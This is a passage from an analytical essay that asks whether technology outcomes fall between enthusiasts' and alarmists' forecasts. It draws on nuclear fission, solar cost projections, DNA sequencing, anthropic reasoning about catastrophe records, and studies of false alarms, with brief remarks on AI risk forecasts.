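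One way to check whether two camps share a premise is to write each camp's forecast as a chain of steps. The enthusiasts' chain might be "someone builds the machine by 2020, it becomes cheap, and then it ends poverty", while the alarmists' might end with "then it escapes". If a step appears in both chains, and both camps would expect little to happen if it failed, that step needs its own probability and evidence. The people best placed to judge it may belong to neither camp, as chemists did in the nanotechnology debate, because people who reject a premise have little reason to join an argument about its consequences. The check is worth making wherever enthusiasts and alarmists agree that something powerful is coming, as many do about AI.

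If nobody has built a technology, we also can't check forecasts of what it would do. Suppose that in 2000 one person thought assemblers, once built, had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thought the chance was 1 percent. Both would have predicted no such catastrophe in a world without assemblers, so its absence doesn't favour either estimate. Recombinant DNA is different because biologists did carry out the experiments that people had feared.

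### Scoring the three claims

| Measure | Low and high forecasts | Outcome | Bracketing claim | Midpoint claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assemblers in 2020 | 0 from Smalley; at least 1 from Joy | 0 | At the edge, by Smalley's figure; undershoot if he is left out | Fails |
| 1993 supercomputers that fit in a pocket, 2015 | 1 million from Drexler; no doubter's figure | About 1 | Can't be scored | Can't be scored |
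| Deaths from runaway replicators | 0 to everyone, if assemblers exist | No assemblers | Can't be scored | Can't be scored |
| World market around 2015 | $1 trillion; no doubter's figure | $26 billion to $1.6 trillion, depending on the definition | Can't be scored | Can't be scored |
| Harm from nanomaterials | No figures | Some toxic materials, no large-scale illness known | Can't be scored | Can't be scored |

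Nanotechnology has crossed neither threshold, so the no-extremes claim holds. Decades of use support this result for evolutionary nanotechnology. Assemblers are one case of a heralded technology failing to arrive on time, so their dangers and benefits remain untested.

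## Technologies that went beyond what either camp forecast

Most of the technologies scored so far had mild outcomes, so the next step is to search for outcomes outside both camps' forecasts. Because this search selects for surprises, it can't show how often they happen, but it may show what they have in common.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the atom

Physicists knew from the first years of the twentieth century that atoms held enormous amounts of energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces a forty-year argument over whether anyone could release it. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that talk of getting power from atoms was "moonshine". He was referring to the means and knowledge then available, but he also said he thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially useful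 scale.

Rutherford had good evidence. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. According to figures he gave in 1936, each split released about 17 times the energy of a one-million-volt proton, but only one proton in 100 million caused a split. The experiment therefore used about six million times as much energy as it released.

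Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read Rutherford's remark in a newspaper and thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, with no need for more neutrons from outside. About 80 rounds of doubling would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

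Szilard didn't know which element would behave this way, and his first guess, beryllium, was wrong. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. By the end of 1938 he had also ruled out indium, and he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, and he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

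Szilard had very little support from eminent physicists. Albert Einstein dismissed attempts to release atomic energy in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote as knowledge advanced. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 percent. Badash and colleagues report that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

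### The size of the jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. The researchers fitted an exponential trend to chemical explosives, starting with gunpowder, and calculated that progress at that rate would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Other reasonable ways of drawing the trend still gave more than 3,000 years.

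Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT. The best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960.

Explosive power per dollar made no such jump. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,400 in 1920 (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but it does not suggest that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than conventional bombs for the same explosive power.

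A technology can jump above its past trend and still fall within the range of forecasts if someone predicted the jump. The chemist Frederick Soddy suggested during the First World War that a pound of matter might release as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons warned that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. With Parsons's figure as the high forecast and a factor of 2 as the low one, the bomb of 1945 scores 0.55 on the log scale, well inside the range, and the weapons of 1960 score 1.05, slightly above it.

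But Parsons was describing the energy in radium, not predicting how powerful a bomb would be. A range from 2 to 2.5 million would also have been useless to anyone planning for the next war. The bomb far exceeded what the most eminent physicists of the 1930s expected.

Atomic energy also arrived earlier than some of its believers expected. H. G. Wells set the atomic war of his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* in 1956. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought in 1924 that people would eventually release useful amounts of atomic energy, but only after they had travelled to the Moon. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought it could come at any time from the near future to a century later.

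### Forecasts of nuclear war and nuclear states

Once the bomb existed, prominent forecasts of its use and spread were too alarming. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow said that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalls that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. The nuclear powers expanded their arsenals during the 1960s instead of cutting them, but the war did not happen, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

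If "certainty" means a 99 percent chance over ten years, Snow was implying a risk of about 37 percent a year. The record rules that out, but not a much smaller risk. At 1 percent a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 44 percent. Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, left open whether the absence of nuclear war was an achievement or "stunning good fortune".

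At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said there might be as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). By 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons. In 2025 the usual count was nine.

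Seven nuclear-armed states is less than half the low end of Kennedy's range for 1975. If the low forecast is four (no further spread) and the high forecast is 20, the outcome scores 0.35 and falls between the two forecasts, so the bracketing claim holds. The forecasters whom Tetlock and colleagues scored in later decades also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons.

Kennedy was arguing for a treaty at the time. *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening* records that he predicted these numbers if countries did not agree to end nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban less than five months later, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968. Kennedy may have overestimated the danger, or governments may have reduced it.

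Nuclear technology was therefore more extreme than some forecasts and less extreme than others. The bomb was far more powerful than leading physicists had thought possible, but fewer countries acquired it than Kennedy feared, and the war Snow predicted did not happen. Civil reactors fell far short of official forecasts.

### The falling cost of solar power

Solar power is a clearer case of a technology exceeding forecasts, because modellers published thousands of projections for the same quantity and period. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams using models of the kind that inform the United Nations' climate panel. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year and was below 6 percent in every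 projection, but the cost fell by 15 percent a year.

A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $54 in 2020 if its cost had fallen 6 percent a year, and $20 if it had fallen 15 percent a year. If the low forecast is no fall and the high forecast is 6 percent a year, the position score for a 15 percent annual fall is 2.6.

The number of projections makes the miss look less likely than it was. If the nine teams had each made one independent forecast, the outcome would have fallen outside their range one time in five by chance, so the size of the miss is more striking than the fact that it happened. Modellers call such figures projections because they describe what would happen under stated assumptions, and Way and colleagues accept that nobody meant them as forecasts. But governments use them to estimate what climate policy will cost.

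Experts asked directly for forecasts were also too cautious. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies against the actual costs. Experts gave central estimates and ranges, as did four simple statistical models that extended past trends using only data available when the forecast began. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were generally closer.

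Even so, both methods underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that the central estimates were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers warned against generalising, because the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and the same policies and market forces affected several of the technologies, so the six results are not fully independent.

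Cost forecasts have remained too pessimistic. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues) reviewed 40 studies published since 2020 and found that most of their projected costs for 2050 were close to costs already seen in the market. For large solar plants in the United States, the projected investment cost for 2050 was 30 percent higher than the current one. Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026) reports that over the past decade solar prices have fallen by 14 percent a year and battery prices by 20 percent a year, while energy forecasts typically still assume only minor improvements.

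### How an experience curve works

One of the methods that did better is the experience curve, also called Wright's law. It is the observation that the cost of some products falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, meaning the total number ever made, doubles. If that share is *r*, then

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For solar modules, climatechange.ie gives *r* as 22.5 percent. Suppose a module costs $100 when the world has made one gigawatt of them. It will cost $77.50 at two gigawatts, about $60 at four, about $47 at eight and, after ten doublings, about $8 at 1,024. Each doubling requires twice as much production as the one before and reduces the cost by fewer dollars, but by the same percentage.

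The cost forecast for a given year therefore depends on how fast production grows. Between 1998 and 2015, global installed solar capacity grew an average of 38 percent a year, while the International Energy Agency repeatedly projected growth of 16 to 30 percent. At 38 percent, capacity doubles about every two years and the $100 module costs $31 after ten years. At 16 percent, it doubles in a little under five years and the module costs $58. A forecaster who knew the right learning rate could still have badly overestimated the cost by underestimating growth.

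If production grows at a steady rate, the experience curve gives the same forecast as a fixed percentage fall in cost each year. The two forecasts for solar modules in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) are almost identical. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether making more modules lowers their cost, or whether research and other changes lower the cost and cheaper modules then sell faster. The distinction matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise production than to someone who only wants to extend the trend.

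The method has performed well in tests on past data. Researchers used it to make about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each based only on data available at its starting date. For periods of up to 20 years, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. Way and colleagues add that a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010, based on an experience curve, was far more accurate than the energy models' forecasts. A better forecast was therefore available in time, much as Szilard had already worked out the principle of a chain reaction.

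An experience curve is useful only for a technology whose cost is already falling, and most technologies are not getting cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, fossil fuel prices are about what they were 140 years ago. Capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Even when a technology is improving, equally defensible versions of the curve can give very different projections from the same learning rate, as *The structure of technological learning* shows for machines that split water to make hydrogen.

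### Why the modellers missed it

Many energy models already included experience curves, but Way and colleagues found that modellers had added two kinds of limit that overrode them. One was a floor cost, below which the price of solar power could never fall, and the other was a cap on how fast people could install it. Without some limit, a model that minimises cost may project solar plants being built faster than is possible. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and both made solar power look more expensive. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors.

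Other assumptions also lowered the models' forecasts for solar power. Official baseline projections assume that existing policies will continue, as Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* explains, but many governments later increased their support. Modellers were also too optimistic about nuclear power and carbon capture, according to climatechange.ie, so their projections relied less on solar power to cut emissions.

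Forecasters may also have faced social pressure. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. He also thought prices could still reach a floor. Solar prices rose for a time in 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material, became expensive.

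### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading DNA fell even faster, but the US National Human Genome Research Institute had set a target that anticipated it. In 2004 the institute began funding new methods, aiming to sequence a human genome for $100,000 within five years and $1,000 within ten. By its own figures, the cost was then about $18.5 million. In 2008 the large sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of short fragments at once, and the cost fell twentyfold in a year. It was about $70,000 in October 2009, $5,700 in October 2014 and $1,200 in October 2015.

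Forecasters often compare such progress with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the cost of sequencing had halved every two years from 2004, a genome would still have cost about $580,000 in 2014. With that as the low forecast and the enthusiasts' $1,000 target as the high one, the outcome scores 0.73. The cost fell far more than the Moore's law trend implied but narrowly missed the target, so sequencing isn't an overshoot if the target counts as a forecast.

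### Fusion power and space settlement

Other technologies fell far short of their enthusiasts' forecasts. According to Badash and colleagues, the physicist Francis Aston calculated in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control this process, called fusion, within two decades. The hydrogen bomb had already released fusion energy in an explosion, but no fusion plant supplies electricity today. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times that much from the grid.

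Space settlement has fallen even further behind forecasts. In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill gave 1988 as the earliest date for a colony of 10,000 people in space. Small rotating crews have since lived on space stations, but nobody has settled in space permanently.

If some doubters expected no effect at all, neither case can count as an undershoot, because an outcome such as the number of illnesses from recombinant DNA can't fall below zero. Overshoots have no such limit, so a tally of surprises may contain more overshoots than undershoots simply because of how the scoring works.

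### What might explain the failures

| Measure | Low and high forecasts | Outcome | Bracketing claim | Midpoint claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per kilogram in 1945 (TNT = 1) | 2 (assumed) and 2.5 million, from Parsons | 4,500 | Holds (0.55); overshoot if only leading physicists of the 1930s count | Holds on log, fails on linear; fails if Parsons is left out |
| Nuclear wars, 1960–1970 | 0 (assumed) and at least 1, from Snow | 0 | At the edge, by the assumed figure | Fails |
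| Nuclear states in 1975 | 4 (assumed) and 20, from Kennedy | About 7 | Holds (0.35) | Holds on log, fails on linear |
| Yearly fall in solar system cost, 2010–2020 | 0 (assumed) and 6 percent | 15 percent | Overshoot (2.6) | Fails |
| Cost of sequencing a genome in 2014 | $580,000 (Moore's law) and $1,000 (official target) | $5,700 | Holds (0.73) | Holds on log, fails on linear |
| Working methods of controlled fusion power in 1975 | 0 (assumed) and at least 1, from Bhabha | 0 | At the edge, by the assumed figure | Fails |
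| People living in space colonies in 1988 | 0 (assumed) and 10,000, from O'Neill | 0 | At the edge, by the assumed figure | Fails |

Solar power is the only technology in this section that exceeded the forecasts even when everyone's are counted. Atomic bombs and the $1,000 genome count as overshoots only if we exclude the people who imagined them well in advance. Including those people keeps both outcomes between the two camps' forecasts, but it makes the range so wide that a forecaster learns little from it.

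With so few cases, any explanation of the large surprises is conjecture. One possible explanation is a physical threshold. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if there is too little material and grows explosively if there is enough, so a moderately powerful first bomb was unlikely. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* compares this to toothpaste sold only in large buckets, where buyers who would have chosen a small tube will pay for a bucket. Similarly, governments had reason to spend heavily on a very powerful weapon at once. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump itself to the vast gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in nuclei.

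A threshold makes moderate outcomes less likely, but knowing that one exists isn't enough to predict which extreme will occur. Fusion power also has a threshold, because a plant has to produce more energy than it uses, and engineers have not yet passed it. Molecular assemblers may be similar. Suppose a device has a 50 percent chance of working, and would supply 1,000 gigawatts if it worked and nothing if it didn't. The average of the two outcomes is 500 gigawatts, which can't happen. Solar panels had no threshold, so thresholds can't be the only reason the heuristic fails.

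Compounding improvement fits solar power and sequencing better, and may also explain why forecasters in 1967 did so well on computers. A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in the outcome. If a forecast assumes that costs will fall 6 percent a year and they fall 15 percent, the forecast cost will be 2.7 times the actual cost after ten years and about 20 times after thirty. Compounding also enlarges overestimates of growth, as it did for electricity demand in the 1970s.

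A third possibility is that some technologies face fewer institutional obstacles. A factory can make millions of identical solar panels, and a household can install a few without waiting for a national programme. A nuclear reactor is a huge project that engineers adapt to each site and regulators must approve. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes research that gives this idea some independent support. Experts rated how complex a technology was and how much customisation it needed. Cost ranges based on those ratings overlapped well with the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, although experts had done badly when asked to estimate costs directly.

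The bomb only partly fits this explanation. It was extremely complicated, but a government at war paid for it and did not have to win over customers, regulators or neighbours. Treaties and diplomacy may later have limited its spread. Politics also affected solar power, since public subsidies created much of the early demand.

Forecasters in several of these cases also shared an assumption that turned out to be wrong. Rutherford and many of his colleagues assumed that releasing atomic energy would require a projectile for every reaction. The energy modellers assumed similar limits on solar power. In the nanotechnology debate, Joy and Kurzweil both assumed that someone would soon build assemblers, and the result was milder than either expected. When forecasters share a wrong assumption, the outcome can therefore be more extreme than any of them predicted if the assumption limits the technology,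 or less extreme if it takes the technology's success for granted.

This explanation fits more of the cases than the others do, but it is also the easiest to invent afterwards, because almost any failed forecast rests on some assumption that looks foolish in hindsight. The explanation would be more convincing if someone listed the shared assumptions in a current debate, said which way each would push the outcome, and later compared those predictions with what happened.

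A larger sample would help to separate these explanations. By 2020 AI Impacts had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers had picked many of the trends because a jump seemed likely, so the count doesn't show how common such jumps are. They also measured departures from past trends rather than from forecasts. Solar power could surprise almost every modeller without such a jump, because it became cheaper at a fairly steady rate.

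## Why a record without catastrophes proves less than it seems

No technology scored so far has crossed the threshold for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. People who cite this history to calm fears about a new technology are inferring a low risk from the absence of past catastrophes. How much they can infer depends on how many cases there are, whether those cases resemble the new technology, and why none of them led to catastrophe.

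### What a count of zero allows

Suppose every technology has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that *n* technologies all avoid catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Laplace's rule first treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then gives more weight to the values that make this clean record more probable. The weighted average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2), which is the estimated probability that the next technology ends in catastrophe.

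The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record without catastrophes would have had a 5 percent chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Technologies without a catastrophe | Laplace's estimate for the next one | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

Five safe technologies therefore can't rule out a risk of 40 percent, let alone the 10 percent that Hubinger gave as a minimum for AI. Ruling out a risk of 10 percent at this level would take 29 safe technologies, and ruling out 1 percent would take 299.

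The bound is an upper limit, so a high bound is not evidence that the risk is high. Laplace's estimate also depends heavily on its starting assumption, which implies a 50 percent chance of catastrophe before any cases are observed. Someone whose initial estimates averaged 1 percent could end up at 0.95 percent after the same five cases, because five cases are too few to change that average much.

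### Which technologies count

Some technologies are more dangerous than others. If 95 out of 100 technologies carried no risk and the other five each had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, all 100 would turn out safely about one time in three. After such a safe record, Laplace's rule would put the risk from the next technology at about 1 percent, which is right on average but 20 times too low if the next one is a dangerous one.

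The cases aren't independent either. Nuclear weapons and engineered microbes have both existed during a long period without war between the major powers. That peace may have made both look safe, and its end could make both more dangerous at once. A hundred cases that all depended on that peace would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

The value of *n* also depends partly on what we choose to count. Genetic engineering can count as one technology or as four, since its laboratory hazards, crops, medicines and germline editing turned out so differently. Molecular assemblers shouldn't count, because nobody has built one. Adding bicycles and zip fasteners could raise *n* above 100 and lower the bound below 3 percent without providing any evidence about dangerous technologies.

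Some of the cases are also unfinished. Counting years instead of technologies deals with this, but does not rule out a high risk. The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war put an upper bound of 3.6 percent on the annual risk, and a risk that high would make a nuclear war in the next century more than 97 percent likely.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

An event that killed everyone could not appear in any record. This is the extreme form of *observation selection*, which distorts a record when some outcomes would have left no one to keep it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated in *Anthropic Shadow* how large the distortion could be.

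In the simplest example given by Ćirković and colleagues, a planet has a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption during some period, and its inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The surviving records understate the true frequency by a factor of 5.5, and this factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

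Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at much higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. But if Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when Earth formed. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. Their result implied a rate below one in a billion per year for the most destructive kind of event.

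Ćirković and colleagues focused mainly on natural hazards, but their reasoning could also apply to any technology capable of killing everyone. If it is right, humanity's survival through the nuclear age is no evidence that the risk of extinction was low.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the whole argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Crisford argues that survivors must also take into account their own survival, which is more likely if the risk was low, and that this cancels out the selection effect.

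Suppose the inhabitants of the volcanic planet find no trace of an eruption, and want to know whether the chance of one was 50 percent or 10 percent. Among planets with survivors, 91 percent would have a clean record at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower one. The clean record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.09, which is the weakness that Ćirković and colleagues identified. But people would survive on 55 percent of planets at the higher risk and 91 percent at the lower one, so survival itself favours the lower risk by a factor of 1.65. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.8. Ignoring observation selection gives the same result, because the chance of no eruption is 90 percent at the lower risk and 50 percent at the higher one, a ratio of 1.8.

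People disagree about whether they may treat their own survival as evidence, given that they could not have observed anything else. Crisford argues that they may, using an example with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival carried no information, the player should be willing to switch guns for a second round. But keeping the same gun gives about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about one chance in 1,000. A reader of Crisford's essay objected that people who only ever see surviving worlds should calculate as if survival were certain, but later withdrew the objection.

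Crisford accepts that the original argument can work if there are very many inhabited planets and we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers at our stage of history. Choosing a different group of observers gives a different answer, and Bostrom himself has argued elsewhere that we should trust such conclusions only when they don't depend much on that choice.

The case for counting survival as evidence seems stronger, but the evidence is often weak. Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) compares a world in which the Cold War had a 99 percent chance of causing extinction with one in which the chance was 10 percent. Two rival theories of how to reason about one's own existence agree that, if both worlds were equally likely beforehand, survival makes the safer one 90 times as likely as the other. The ratio is this large because the first risk is so extreme,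 and survival would barely shift the odds between risks of 10 percent and 1 percent.

People who survived a very dangerous century by luck could also calculate correctly and still underestimate the danger. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which treats the subject as ordinary statistical inference, notes that such inference does not guarantee a good answer from every possible set of data.

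A long enough record can overcome most of these problems. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also tested several models of how long a species might need to become able to study its own past. In the most plausible models, observation selection changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. If extinction were frequent, the few species that survived to study their past would mostly have developed that ability quickly, so their records would be short.

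Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say no similar guarantee exists for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare. The record for nuclear weapons is about 2,500 times shorter than the one the researchers used.

### Near misses

Observation selection matters much less for disasters that leave survivors. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would leave billions of people to record it, so its absence from history is evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely. Taylor reports a related argument from Michael Vassar that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so if such wars were very likely, most people alive after 1945 would expect to find one in their past.

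Incidents that nearly led to nuclear war are evidence too. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By several accounts its captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five approaching American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

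The risk of war from such incidents depends on how often they happen and how likely each is to escalate. If there had been five incidents, each with a 10 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of all five ending safely would have been 59 percent. At 30 percent each, it would have been 17 percent. By the formula for a count of zero, five safe endings are compatible with a chance of escalation as high as 45 percent per incident.

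Near misses therefore show occasions when war could have started but didn't, though not how close each one came to war. Optimists can point out that someone stopped the escalation every time, but pessimists can reply that governments kept many incidents secret for years, so there may have been more near misses than we know about.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that if CFC production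 had kept growing, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

Someone who looked only at the outcome could count ozone depletion as a false alarm. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* examines when the first credible scientific warning of each hazard came and what the authorities then did. Anyone scoring past warnings needs both facts to tell a mistaken warning from a successful one. The ozone warning was fairly clearly successful, because scientists understood the chemistry and had measured serious damage before the controls took effect.

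The Millennium Bug, which could make older programs mistake 2000 for 1900, is harder to classify. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Critics of the spending note that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare and also had few serious problems. Its defenders answer that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that all of them benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. The fault was real, and in Sheffield, England, it made a hospital computer miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women.

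The comparison between countries suggests that some organisations spent too much and could have fixed minor faults as they appeared. But it can't show what would have happened if nobody had corrected anything, because no country was in that position. Pitcher's claim that preparation prevented the disasters may therefore be true of the most important systems, even if much of the spending was unnecessary.

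The safe record of recombinant DNA and the outcome for the ozone layer both count in favour of the no-extremes claim. Prevention probably explains little of the first but much of the second, because governments protected the ozone layer by acting on an alarming forecast. Had they assumed in 1987 that the danger would turn out moderate, the claim might have a worse record today. We can't safely count outcomes that depended on precautions as evidence for a heuristic that discourages them.

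### How many alarms were false?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked each case against scientific reviews.

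Only four of the 88 met their definition: the American responses to swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. About a third were real risks, including acid rain. In another third, the science was still too uncertain to show that the activity was harmless. The rest were mostly alarms that regulators had not acted on, or cases in which critics had considered only part of the risk.

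The definition accounts for some of this result. A case counted only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but it didn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Some verdicts would also change with time. Hansen and Tickner left open whether mobile phones cause cancer, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link to brain cancer.

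Four out of 88 is therefore the share of alleged overreactions that passed a strict test, not the share of all warnings that turn out false. Most of the allegations came from a few books. The study does show that lists of false alarms are unreliable, since about a third of their entries were real dangers.

The sociologist Allan Mazur assembled a better sample for a base rate by taking 31 public controversies over technology from an earlier researcher's list covering 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur judged 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 percent. Warnings that began with normal research at a recognised scientific institution were more often valid than those from government agents or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how often it was valid. But the warnings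 concerned threats to health, so we can't use even this sample to estimate how often a warning of civilisation-scale catastrophe is right.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives evidence that people repeatedly worry too much about new technology. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben, a psychologist, compares this with present fears about social media and describes a cycle of four stages. The public becomes worried, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory from the last technology. Before they can give useful advice, the public starts worrying about a newer technology and the cycle begins again.

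This is a good reason to be suspicious of an alarm that closely resembles earlier ones. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that at least some present concerns about AI may fade as worries about portable cameras did. But Orben describes how worry rises and falls, without counting how often it was justified. In her account, people may move on before anyone has settled the question.

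Familiarity alone can also make worry fade. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that people are less inclined to believe a technology corrupts the young once they have personal experience of it. That could mean they have learned it is harmless, or only got used to it. In 1935, a writer whom Orben quotes listed the car, the telephone and comic strips among the novelties that had alarmed parents. Few people now panic about cars, even though they are involved in most of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year.

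### The typical outcome and the expected loss

Even if most alarms were false, it would not follow that people should ignore them. Suppose that 95 percent of technologies cause a loss of 1 unit and 5 percent cause a loss of 1,000. The typical loss is 1, but the expected loss, or the average over many cases, is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.95

The rare cases account for 50 of the 50.95 units of average loss, or 98 percent. Someone who always forecast a loss of 1 would be right 95 percent of the time but would underestimate the average loss by a factor of 51.

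A short record would probably hide the mistake. Five technologies in a row would all have the small loss 77 percent of the time, and 20 in a row would 36 percent of the time. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a similar problem in the history of war, where a few enormous conflicts dominate the death toll. Wars appear to be getting deadlier in the raw figures but less deadly in figures adjusted for world population. Both readings are naive because another extreme war could change the apparent trend.

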